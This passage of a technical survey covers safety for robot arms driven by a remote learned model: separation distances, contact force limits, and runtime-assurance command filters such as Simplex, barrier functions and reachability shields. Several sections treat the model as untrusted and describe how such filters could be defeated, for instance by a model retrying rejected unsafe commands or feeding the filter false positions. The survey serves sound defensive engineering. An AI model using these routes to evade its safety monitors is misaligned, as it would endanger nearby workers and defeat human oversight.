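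Kianoush, Savazzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments*, do count detection time. Their system fuses radar and other signals partly in the cloud, and at close range it took 90 milliseconds to locate a worker to within 0.28 m on average. They calculated a separation distance of 0.63 m for an arm moving at 0.5 m/s, but they assumed that the worker moves no faster than the arm. For a worker walking at 1.6 m/s, the distance is about 1.03 m, which is more than the 1 m range of their close-range mode. The arm would have to slow down whenever that mode was in use, and even at 0.15 m/s it would need about 0.99 m.

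### How people can still get too close

Keeping the correct distance does not protect people if the sensor fails to detect them in time. Cameras lose sight of people most easily at close range, where the robot's arm blocks the view, and a large box in the gripper makes this worse. The model chooses the arm's posture, so a bad model can create a blind spot. DGUV's solution for an overhead 3D sensor is to extend the zone up to the sensor, so that any large object blocking the view counts as an intrusion and stops the robot. Detection software can also miss people. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues' system detected people in 91.5% of cases in the stop zone, but in only 57.4% in the outermost zone.

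ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling. If someone ran at 4 m/s toward the example arm and the sensor triggered at 1.4 m, the runner would reach the arm while it was still moving at about 0.5 m/s. Stopping the arm in time would take a separation of 2.6 m. The standard also applies only to people aged 14 and over, so an integrator cannot rely on its values where younger children may be present.

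People can also go under or over a zone. DGUV had 43 school students try to crawl beneath an invisible zone, and 41 managed it when the gap was 300 mm high, but only one did at 200 mm. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 allowed a gap of 300 mm. The current edition sets 200 mm for zones that only detect whole-body access, unless a risk assessment for an industrial site shows that 300 mm is enough. A person can also lean over a scanner's flat zone and reach up to 1.2 m past its edge. Using that figure for C would raise the example arm's distance to at least 2.3 m.

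Where several robots surround one person, the integrator must calculate a distance for each hazard zone. Two example arms facing each other across an aisle must each stay 1.4 m from anyone between them. If the arms can come within 2.8 m of each other, at least one must slow down whenever someone is in between. A person backing away from one arm may walk toward the other, so each arm must react independently. Detection also takes longer with more people present. In tests by Amaya-Mejía and colleagues, a second person raised the average reaction time from 36 to 54 milliseconds, so an integrator should measure the delay with as many people present as the site allows.

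## Limiting force where robots and people may touch

Speed and separation monitoring keeps people about 1.4 m from the example arm at full speed, which rules out jobs where a worker and the arm handle the same box. For such jobs, an integrator can use power and force limiting (PFL), which allows contact with people but keeps force and pressure below the limits that ISO 10218-2 adopted from ISO/TS 15066. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the annex that lists these limits is not binding, but integrators must measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts and assess contact with the face and head separately.

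### Impact and clamping

In a transient contact, the arm bumps into a body part that can move away. In a quasi-static contact, it traps the body part against something, such as a bench, and may keep pressing. ISO/TS 15066 limits the force on a trapped hand to 140 N, roughly the weight of a 14 kg object, but allows 280 N in an impact of less than half a second. It doubles the limit in this way for every body region except the forehead and the face.

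The safety controller needs a different setting for each case. A force limit caps how hard the arm pushes, which protects a trapped hand, but it acts too late for an impact. In the contact model described below, the force peaks about 4 ms after contact for a hand and about 33 ms after contact for a chest. The safety controller in the earlier example takes 50 ms to detect a violation and remove power, so only a limit on the speed before contact can keep the impact below its threshold.

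Factory presets can allow more force than is permitted on some parts of the body. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the loosest preset on Universal Robots' UR10e allows a tool force of 250 N and the second strictest allows 120 N. At 250 N, the arm could squeeze a hand with nearly twice the permitted force. Even 120 N exceeds the limits for the abdomen (110 N) and the face (65 N).

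### Where the thresholds came from

In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of the limits, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) trace them to two sources. One is a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person began to feel pain. The other is an earlier set of force limits recommended by German accident insurers. Both covered only slow, sustained pressure, so the impact limits depend on the doubling factor.

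According to Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the Mainz results support the pressure limits, which apply when a fairly small, hard part of the robot clamps someone. The force limits for blunt contact, which determine how fast the arm may move, come from a literature survey with unverified data, and Behrens and colleagues call them preliminary.

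One study tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. For clamping, an operator pressed a probe slowly into the skin. For impacts, the operator swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer reported slight pain. Men and women had different thresholds in some body regions, so a single limit cannot suit a mixed workforce equally well.

The limits mark the onset of pain because ISO/TS 15066 does not accept even slight injuries, and pain normally begins at a lower force than injury. Behrens and colleagues confirmed this on the arms and legs before testing more delicate places. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a trial with 40 men, pain began on average at 24 to 107 N, depending on the body part, and reached the maximum they could bear at 90 to 430 N.

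Individual pain thresholds vary widely around these averages. The lowest average, 24 N, had a standard deviation of 17 N. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, an impact trial with 37 volunteers, compared its results with those of earlier studies at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, the force at which three-quarters of people would feel pain. The results still differed considerably because each study used different contact conditions. Assessors should therefore treat the thresholds as approximate.

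### From force to speed

The specification converts a force limit into a speed limit with a model of two masses and a spring. The robot, with effective mass m_r, hits a body part of mass m_h at a relative speed v. The soft tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness k. It compresses until the robot and the body part move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is highest. Conservation of momentum gives the energy stored in the tissue:

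E = ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_h + 1/m_r

A spring that pushes back with force F stores this much energy:

E = F²/(2k)

Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F/√(μk)

In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) call this limit too cautious, partly because the specification assumes a collision with no rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that the derivation does not need that assumption, because the force peaks before any rebound starts.

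For m_r, the specification takes half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the payload. For the loaded example arm, m_r is 20/2 + 5 = 15 kg. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, which gives μ = 0.577 kg:

v = 280/√(0.577 × 75,000) = 1.35 m/s

A chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, which gives μ = 10.9 kg:

v = 280/√(10.9 × 25,000) = 0.54 m/s

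The table applies the same calculation to other body regions, using the specification's values as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The last column follows Zanella and colleagues, who treat a trapped body part as immovable and apply the lower clamping limit.

| Body region | Clamping limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Highest speed, free to move away | Highest speed, trapped |
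|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Neck | 150 N | 50 N/mm | 1.2 kg | 1.27 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.30 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

The hand and the chest have the same force limit, but a hand is light and moves when hit. At 1.0 m/s, the example arm would stay within the limit for a free hand but hit a chest with about 520 N, nearly twice what the specification allows. To protect the chest, the integrator would set the tool speed limit to about 0.49 m/s, which leaves room for the controller's 0.05 m/s inaccuracy.

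That setting does not protect the face. At 0.49 m/s, the arm would hit a face with about 250 N, almost four times the force limit, and a bad model could cause this without exceeding the speed limit. Slowing the arm to 0.13 m/s everywhere would make a 1 m movement take almost 8 seconds. Using safety planes to keep the tool below head height is more practical, although a worker may still bend down.

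Because v is a relative speed, it includes the person's movement. Someone who walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s exceeds every speed in the table, and no limit on the robot can prevent that.

Trapping makes the largest difference. The specification lowers the force limit for a trapped hand but leaves the hand's 0.6 kg in the formula, as if it could still move away. For the example arm, this gives a speed limit of 0.67 m/s. At that speed, the model predicts a force of about 710 N if the hand cannot move at all, five times the 140 N limit. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification may underestimate the risk in such cases, especially for hands, arms and the neck.

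They also calculated how much a robot must slow down when it has to assume the worst case. For a light arm with no payload, the average permitted speed was 1.5 m/s for contact with a chest that could move away. If the robot could not tell which body part it might hit, or whether it might trap that part, the limit was 0.10 m/s. A safety-rated camera system that recognized body parts could restore much of the lost speed.

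### What collision tests found

Svarny and colleagues made 2,250 collision measurements with three robots. The UR10e and the KUKA LBR iiwa are arms for work near people, while the KUKA Cybertech is a conventional industrial robot that weighs about 255 kg. Each robot struck a force gauge that imitated the back of a hand, at speeds between 0.2 and 0.7 m/s. The gauge either slid away on rails or stayed fixed. The team tested the robots with and without an air-filled protective skin. The skin served either as padding alone or also as a sensor that stopped the robot.

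When the gauge could slide away, no robot exceeded 280 N at any speed tested, including the Cybertech without a skin. Padding reduced the peak force by 40% to 46%. Using the skin to stop the robot made almost no further difference, which fits the earlier estimate that the force of an impact peaks before a controller can react.

With the gauge fixed, the formula was sometimes too strict and sometimes too loose. For the UR10e, it allowed 0.26 m/s during the first half second, treating the hand as immovable. At one of three positions, the uncovered arm on its loosest preset exceeded 280 N even at 0.2 m/s, the slowest speed tested. After the first half second, the formula allowed only 0.13 m/s, which was too strict for the UR10e because the arm bounced back instead of continuing to press. The iiwa kept pressing, and without a skin it exceeded the 140 N clamping limit at 0.2 m/s at two of the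 three positions.

The choice of safety input mattered more than the formula. Using the skin to trigger the UR10e's safeguard stop reduced the peak force against the fixed gauge by an average of 10%, while using it to trigger the emergency stop reduced the force by 56% and made 0.45 m/s safe at all three positions. The arm took about the same time to begin either stop, so the difference came from how it behaved while stopping.

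Svarny and colleagues also extended the formula to include the energy that padding absorbs, which brought its predictions closer to their measurements. With their 16 mm pad, the example arm's allowed speed for a trapped hand would rise from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s. The padding helps only where it covers the part that hits someone, and a gripper or payload often has none.

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) examined a contact that ISO/TS 15066 defines inconsistently, in which the robot traps a hand but pulls back within half a second. Under one reading, this contact is transient because it is brief. Under another, it is quasi-static because the hand cannot move away. The team calculated speed limits for four commercial arms and got 1.25 to 1.29 m/s when they treated the hand as free, but 0.28 to 0.40 m/s when they treated it as immovable. Two competent assessors could therefore approve speeds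 for the same arm that differ by a factor of three or four.

Kirschner and colleagues did not test the higher speeds on a trapped hand because they expected the force to exceed the gauge's 500 N limit. At the lower speeds, the formula predicted 280 N, but the measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 N. One arm produced 427 N at one position and 292 N when it reached 20 cm farther out. For a trapped back, the formula was too conservative at the lower speeds, and the forces stayed between 147 and 311 N against a limit of 420 N. For these contacts, they recommend using maps of force measured at different speeds and positions instead of the formula.

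Finding a safe speed by measurement for one position and one body part took about 50 minutes, so three positions and two body parts would take more than five hours. With a conventional program, the integrator can measure only the few places where the arm might hit someone. A remote model may generate a new path for each task, so the integrator has to look for the worst position in the permitted workspace and set the limits for that position.

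### Hazards that the limits miss

The thresholds do not cover sharp objects. ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the robot's surface, but a remote model may have the robot pick up a screwdriver or a metal sheet. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) swung a weighted pendulum at pig feet, a substitute for human hands, in 1,080 glancing impacts. The lowest energies that cut or grazed the skin were about 0.8 joules for a metal edge, 1.1 for a thin sheet and 2.7 for a wedge.

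At the 1.35 m/s that the formula permits for a hand, the example arm, with its effective mass of 15 kg, has almost 14 joules of kinetic energy. To stay below 0.8 joules, it could move no faster than about 0.32 m/s. Direct hits cut the skin at less than half the energy of glancing ones, which lowers the limit to about 0.23 m/s. Even these speeds may be too high, because a few cuts occurred at the gentlest settings the team tried.

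A blunt object can also exceed the pressure limit if only a small part of it touches the person. Zanella and colleagues point out that when pressure sets the limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area. If the arm turns a box so that a corner would hit first, and the corner has a quarter of the area the integrator assumed, the permitted speed falls to a quarter. For the chest, that would mean 0.13 m/s instead of 0.54 m/s.

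A heavier payload matters less. The chest limit is 0.63 m/s with an empty gripper, 0.54 m/s with 5 kg and 0.49 m/s with 10 kg, and the limit for a free hand hardly changes. ISO 10218-2 now requires the instruction handbook to state the effective masses and contact areas, but those figures hold only while the robot carries what the integrator expected. The integrator can make sure of this by fitting a gripper that holds only certain boxes, or by keeping tools out of the arm's reach. The formula also ignores temperature, so a hot tool can burn someone at any speed. (A later section covers objects that are dangerous because of what they are or how the robot uses them.)

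The limits are least reliable for the head and neck. Under the formula, the example arm may hit a neck at 1.27 m/s, almost as fast as it may hit a hand. Yet the physicians who advised Behrens and colleagues excluded the neck muscle from the study, because an impact there could damage nerves that control essential functions. The study did not test eyes either. On the face it tested the chewing muscle, and its blunt test surface was a foam disk 3 cm wide. A narrow gripper finger could injure an eye at a force well below the 65 N limit for the face.

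## Checking each command before it reaches the motors

A fixed speed limit must suit the worst contact anywhere in the workspace, so it also slows the example arm where a collision would do little harm. An onboard computer can be more precise if it checks each command against the current state of the arm and its surroundings. This is runtime assurance, which means checking an untrusted controller while it runs and overriding it before the robot leaves its safety envelope, the set of allowed positions, speeds, forces and distances. On a robot, a command filter does this by passing, altering or replacing each command before the motors execute it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime assurance as a practical complement to testing and proof, because engineers cannot yet fully verify a realistic system with learned parts.

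### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime assurance builds on the Simplex architecture from the 1990s. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe its parts in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022). The main controller does the robot's work and does not have to be trusted, so engineers verify only the other parts. In the example, the main controller is the remote model, together with any learned component on the arm. The fallback controller does something simple and safe, which for the arm means braking to a standstill. A monitor watches the arm's state and the proposed command, and switching logic decides which controller's output reaches the motors.

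The hard part is deciding when to switch to the fallback. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) call a state admissible if it violates no safety condition, and recoverable if the fallback could take over from it and keep every later state admissible. Suppose the example arm's tool is 10 cm from a safety plane, moving toward it at 1.0 m/s, and the loaded arm can brake at 2 m/s². The state is admissible because the tool has not crossed the plane. But the arm needs 25 cm to stop, so the tool will cross at about 0.77 m/s even if the fallback brakes immediately. The monitor therefore has to switch while the state is still recoverable, rather than wait for a violation.

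The monitor usually calculates what would happen if the proposed command ran for one control interval and the fallback then took over. If any state along the way could be inadmissible, the fallback takes over immediately. Each command that passes leaves the arm in a recoverable state, and the fallback never leaves the recoverable set, so an arm that starts in the set stays in it.

The recoverable set is harder to find when the fallback does more than brake. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used a learned controller to steer a delivery robot along a 2 m wide sidewalk, with a conventional path-following controller as the fallback. They calculated the recoverable set as the positions and headings from which the fallback would return the robot to its path without letting it stray more than 1 m. They also required the fallback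 to stay in control for a minimum time, because switching rapidly between two stable controllers can make a robot unstable.

The designer must also decide what ends an intervention. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish filters that return control as soon as the danger passes from latched ones, which wait for a release condition such as a person's approval. With the first kind, a bad model could keep driving the arm toward the same plane. A latched filter can hold control until someone finds out why it acted.

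### A filter for one direction of motion

For an arm moving straight toward a plane, the look-ahead rule fits on one line. Let *d* be the distance to the plane, *v* the commanded speed, *a* the braking deceleration and *T* the time before braking can begin. The filter allows the speed only if

vT + v²/(2a) ≤ d

The first term is the distance the tool covers before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance. Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

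v = √(a²T² + 2ad) − aT

With *a* = 2 m/s² and *T* = 0.05 s, the limit at 30 cm from the plane is 1.0 m/s, because at that speed the tool travels 5 cm before braking and 25 cm while braking. At 10 cm, the limit is about 0.54 m/s, and it falls to zero at the plane.

Suppose the model keeps commanding 1.0 m/s. One interval after the tool passes the 30 cm mark, it is 25 cm from the plane and the filter allows 0.90 m/s. After another interval, the limit falls to 0.81 m/s. Each reduction requires a deceleration slightly below 2 m/s², which the arm can manage, so the tool slows smoothly and never crosses the plane. A command of 1.5 m/s would produce the same motion.

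### The same rule as a control barrier function

A control barrier function expresses the rule as a safety margin and limits how fast that margin may shrink. For the arm, the margin is

h = d − vT − v²/(2a)

and the arm is safe while *h* is zero or more. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. A large margin may shrink quickly, but a margin of zero may not shrink at all. If *u* is the arm's acceleration toward the plane, the condition becomes

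u ≤ (γh − v)/(T + v/a)

With γ = 10 per second and a tool approaching the plane at 1.0 m/s, the filter allows an acceleration of up to 1.8 m/s² at a distance of 50 cm, though the separate speed limit still applies. At 40 cm, the arm may hold its speed but not increase it. If it is still moving at 1.0 m/s, it must brake at a minimum of 0.9 m/s² at 35 cm and 1.8 m/s² at 30 cm. A smaller γ makes the arm brake earlier and more gently.

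Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the model's command by solving a small optimization problem, usually a quadratic program, that minimizes the squared difference between the two. Suppose the tool is 10 cm from the plane and the model's command is 0.8 m/s toward the plane and 0.6 m/s along it. A filter that works on speeds would reduce the speed toward the plane to 0.54 m/s and leave the speed along it unchanged, whereas a Simplex monitor would switch to the fallback and stop the arm.

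This makes barrier functions attractive for learned models, which may respond badly when something keeps stopping the robot. But a valid barrier function is hard to find for a complicated robot. This is an open problem for nonlinear systems with limited actuators, according to Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They add that some systems need a harder kind of optimization whose maximum running time is difficult to guarantee, and that conflicting constraints can leave no permitted command. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the optimization finds no answer.

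Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier functions eliminate the abrupt back-and-forth switching, or chatter, of Simplex, but Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a weakness of barrier functions, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly. Both can be right, because barrier functions give a smooth output for a smooth input, but sensor readings are noisy.

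### What engineers must verify in each variant

In classic Simplex, engineers prove in advance that the fallback works from every recoverable state and that the monitor switches to it in time. Abdi and colleagues point out that the original design gives no protection if the operating system crashes the monitor or the fallback. They propose restarting the whole computer from read-only memory whenever a critical task misses its deadline, which is possible because many embedded computers restart very quickly. Their method assumes that a fault can stop the trusted code from producing output but never change that output, so it would not stop an intruder who alters the code while it runs.

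System-Level Simplex moves the monitor and the fallback to separate hardware, so the safety proof no longer depends on the main computer's operating system. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) used this arrangement against malware. Stuxnet motivated the work. This worm drove industrial motors that normally ran at 807 to 1,210 Hz to 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, while operators saw normal readings. In the *S3A* prototype, which balanced a pendulum, a programmable chip could take over from an infected controller. The chip also timed the controller's code and detected changes in running time as small as 0.6 microseconds.

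The timing check would help little with a remote model, because response times vary with the network and the operator updates the model often. The separate chip would still help, because it does not depend on the main controller. But the design assumes that only authorized engineers can reach the chip and that nobody updates the system remotely. A company that updates the filters on 10,000 arms over the internet would break the second assumption.

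Black-Box Simplex also removes the need to prove the fallback in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof with a check at every step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback planner, which may be a neural network, builds a sequence that starts with this command and ends in a state where the robot can remain safely, such as standstill.
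3. The checker simulates the whole sequence. If the robot stays safe throughout, the checker stores the sequence and the robot executes its first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the robot executes the next command of the last sequence that passed.

The example arm would thus always have a complete braking plan in memory. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller does, provided that it starts with one safe sequence and the checker never accepts an unsafe one. Because a checker that rejected everything would be safe but useless, they also prove that the main controller keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable and the planner and checker are as good as possible. In one simulation, two F-16s collided under neural networks alone, while the checks kept all 15 aircraft in the group apart. The method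 needs more computation on the robot and relies on an accurate model of its motion.

A reachability shield works similarly but allows for uncertainty. Instead of simulating one path, it calculates every position that the robot and nearby people could reach while the robot carries out the command and then stops.

| Variant | What engineers must verify in advance | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
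| Classic Simplex | Fallback, monitor and switching logic, plus the software they share with the main controller | A crash of the shared computer |
| System-Level Simplex | Fallback, monitor and switching logic on their own hardware | Someone altering that hardware |
| Black-Box Simplex | The checker, the motion model and one safe starting sequence | A motion model that is wrong |
| Barrier-function filter | The barrier function, and that a permitted command always exists | An optimization that finds no answer in time |
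| Reachability shield | The checker, and limits on how the robot and people can move | A person who moves faster than the limit |

A robot with several controllers may need several of these systems, and they may have to switch together. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) studies a small rover with one controller that chooses destinations and another that steers. When the battery runs low, the first controller's fallback sends the rover back to the last power station. Only the steering fallback guarantees that the trip will stay within the remaining energy, so both controllers have to switch to their fallbacks. An arm on a mobile base has the same problem, since stopping the arm does little to protect a bystander if the base keeps driving.

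### A reachability shield for arms

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes SARA shield, a reachability shield for robots that may touch people. It combines the two approaches of the preceding sections by letting the arm move fast while nobody can reach it and limiting the arm's energy when contact is possible.

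In each control cycle, the shield adds a braking maneuver along the same path to the next small piece of the planned motion. It then calculates the space that each robot link and each human body part could occupy until the arm is at rest. If the arm needs 0.3 s to stop, a hand moving at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 48 cm of its measured position, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay. If no link's space overlaps with any body part's, the motion is safe.

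If they do overlap, the shield checks whether the arm could trap the body part. Trapping needs a second surface, such as a table or another robot link, within the person's reach. The gap must also be narrower than the body part, and the link must be moving toward the surface. The shield applies the energy limit for clamping if trapping is possible, and the limit for free contact if it isn't. The arm executes the motion only if its energy is below that limit whenever contact is possible. Otherwise, it brakes using the last maneuver that passed the check.

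Whether the hand can move away matters most for sharp objects. The shield's limit for a metal edge against a hand is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if it cannot. The example arm, with an effective mass of 15 kg, could therefore move such an edge at about 0.22 m/s and 0.05 m/s respectively. For a blunt surface, the limit is 0.49 joules in both cases, which allows about 0.26 m/s. The force formula in the previous section allowed 1.35 m/s against a free hand. The shield is much stricter because its limit applies to all of the arm's energy, although a light hand would move away before absorbing most of it.

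To measure the loss in productivity, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have progressed along a pick-and-place path next to these people. The table gives the average progress over 30 trials with a blunt tool, relative to an arm without protection.

| Method | Progress |
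|---|---|
| Stop whenever a person is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when a person is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming the person stands still | 83.4% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

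With a sharp tool, the shield scored 92.5%. People may behave differently beside a moving arm, so the team ran the real robot next to a person. In that test, the shield reached 93.7% of the unprotected arm's progress, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. The arm in these tests had an effective mass of only about 4.3 kg at the contact point, so it could move at 0.48 m/s without exceeding 0.49 joules. The heavier example arm would have to slow down more and would probably score lower.

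The team also tested whether the arm kept to its energy limits. The arm struck a force gauge, which represented five body parts, with four tool shapes, and no measurement exceeded the limit. It then struck a pendulum of 1.1 to 6.1 kg, and the energy transferred always stayed below the threshold. In the gauge tests, however, the team entered the position of the body part by hand, so they did not test the system's ability to find a person, which the proof also depends on.

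The shield's proof also assumes that no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s, although ISO 13855 uses 2.0 m/s for hands and arms. At the higher speed, a hand could cover 60 cm during a 0.3 s stop instead of 48 cm, so a fast reach could cause a contact that the shield had ruled out. The proof does not cover someone who pushes into the arm. An engineer could enter a higher hand speed, but the arm would then slow down more often.

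### A system already in service: Auto GCAS

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance in fighter aircraft since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up now. When that path comes too close to the terrain, it flies that maneuver itself. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

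According to Air Combat Command, developers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Technicians were still maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026 (Air Education and Training Command, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

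Auto GCAS, which automatically steers an aircraft away from the ground, supports the principle of an onboard safety layer, but its designers trusted the pilot's intentions because the pilot also wanted to avoid the ground. They ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to, and the designers used the results to make the system act only when about 1.5 seconds remained. Pilots can turn the system off, which helped them trust it, and it does not intervene if a supporting subsystem fails.

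A filter for a remote model needs the opposite of the last two choices. The model must not be able to turn the filter off, and a fault in the filter should stop the arm.

### A proof is different from a certificate

A mathematical proof covers an algorithm and a model of the robot. A certified safety function, such as the example arm's PL d speed limit, also has a stated rate of dangerous failures and an assessment of the sensors, electronics and software that carry it out. If an engineer runs a proved filter on an ordinary computer, the operating system can freeze, the code can contain a mistake the proof didn't cover, or an intruder can replace the program. Thumm and colleagues describe their method as certifiable because it accounts for delays and measurement errors, but an assessor would still have to examine the computer, the code and the system that tracks people.

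An integrator can put an uncertified filter in front of the certified limits to make motion smoother and stops rarer. But if the assessor gives the filter no credit, the worst case is still that the arm reaches 1.2 m/s or overshoots a plane by 24 cm. If the integrator raises the certified speed limit because the filter will slow the arm near people, the filter becomes a safety function and needs the same assessment as the certified limits. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance adds components that can fail and gives attackers more targets, and they advise against it where a simple, verifiable controller would do.

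Aviation has begun to close this gap. The standards body ASTM based F3269, its standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, on Simplex. A second version allows other kinds of filter.

### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof for the one-dimensional filter depends on values for the braking deceleration, the distance and the delay, and an error in any of them can let the tool cross the plane.

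If the arm brakes at only 1.5 m/s² because it is carrying something heavy, the tool overshoots the plane by 8 cm and crosses it at 0.5 m/s. The engineer can avoid this by assuming the worst braking performance with the heaviest possible load, or by using a motion model that includes a bounded disturbance. Both make the filter more restrictive all the time.

If the real delay is 0.15 s instead of 0.05 s, the tool crosses at 0.63 m/s and overshoots by 10 cm. Average computing times are a poor guide to this risk. In hardware tests by Jäger and colleagues (2026), a Simplex decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, almost 150 times as long, though still less than a tenth of their control interval. Thumm and colleagues' shield averaged 0.41 milliseconds on a laptop processor, but an integrator would also need to know its longest time. If the robot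 has a stored braking plan, as in Black-Box Simplex, a late result only causes an unnecessary stop.

The state estimate is the hardest to guarantee. A 4 cm error in the measured distance lets the tool cross at 0.4 m/s, and missing a person can be much worse. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that the guarantee can survive any change of model, even to a hostile one in the middle of a task. For this to hold, the filter must permit only safe commands, the fallback must be sound, and the model must have no other route to the motors and no influence on how the filter calculates the set of permitted commands. A filter that gets people's positions from the remote model fails the last condition.

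Wan and colleagues also found a weakness in filters that judge one command at a time with a statistical test. If the test passes an unsafe command 5% of the time and its errors are independent, a model that proposes 10 different unsafe commands has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. With 50 attempts, the chance is 92%. This can happen even if the model isn't hostile, because many planners try again after a rejection. A fixed calculation such as the braking rule gives the same answer every time, so the remaining risk lies in the measurements it uses.

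Better calculation cannot make up for missing information. If a box in the gripper hides the space behind it, the filter may receive the same readings whether or not a person is there. Wan and colleagues' result then implies that if a filter allows the motion 95% of the time when the space is empty, it will also allow the motion at least 95% of the time when someone is standing there. The integrator has to add a sensor with a different view or accept that the arm will stop whenever the view is blocked.

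## How command filters have performed with learned robot policies

Since late 2025, several research groups have placed command filters between learned policies and robot motors and counted the collisions. A policy is a controller that turns observations into movements, and a VLA is one kind. The filters prevented most collisions, but many of the policies with filtered commands failed at their tasks.

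Most of these tests use SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA*. It has 16 tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each task has two versions, one with an everyday object near the target and one with the object in the arm's path. Each of these 32 scenes has 50 random layouts, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The benchmark's code normally records a collision if the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm. The policy in most of the tests is π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence.

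### Collisions and completed tasks

AEGIS, a filter by Hu and colleagues, first uses a vision-language model to name the object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the camera image, and depth data give its position. AEGIS then encloses the object and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids and uses a barrier function to keep the two apart. With AEGIS, the policy π0.5 avoided collisions in 68.9% of episodes, compared with 17.1% without it. Its task completion rate also rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because an obstacle that falls over can block the target.

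AEGIS protects only the gripper. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. The filter builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth data and solves Poisson's equation on it. The solution is zero at every surface and positive in free space, so it serves as a safety margin for clutter of any shape. The filter checks hundreds of points on the arm and the held object against this margin. The table gives the results, including those from rerunning AEGIS under the same rules.

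| Method | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but it finished fewer tasks, so the two were about equal on tasks completed safely. Most of the reduction in collisions came from protecting the held object. VLPSA adds each new object to the arm's outline when the gripper closes on it, whereas a certified safety controller uses whatever tool shape the integrator entered.

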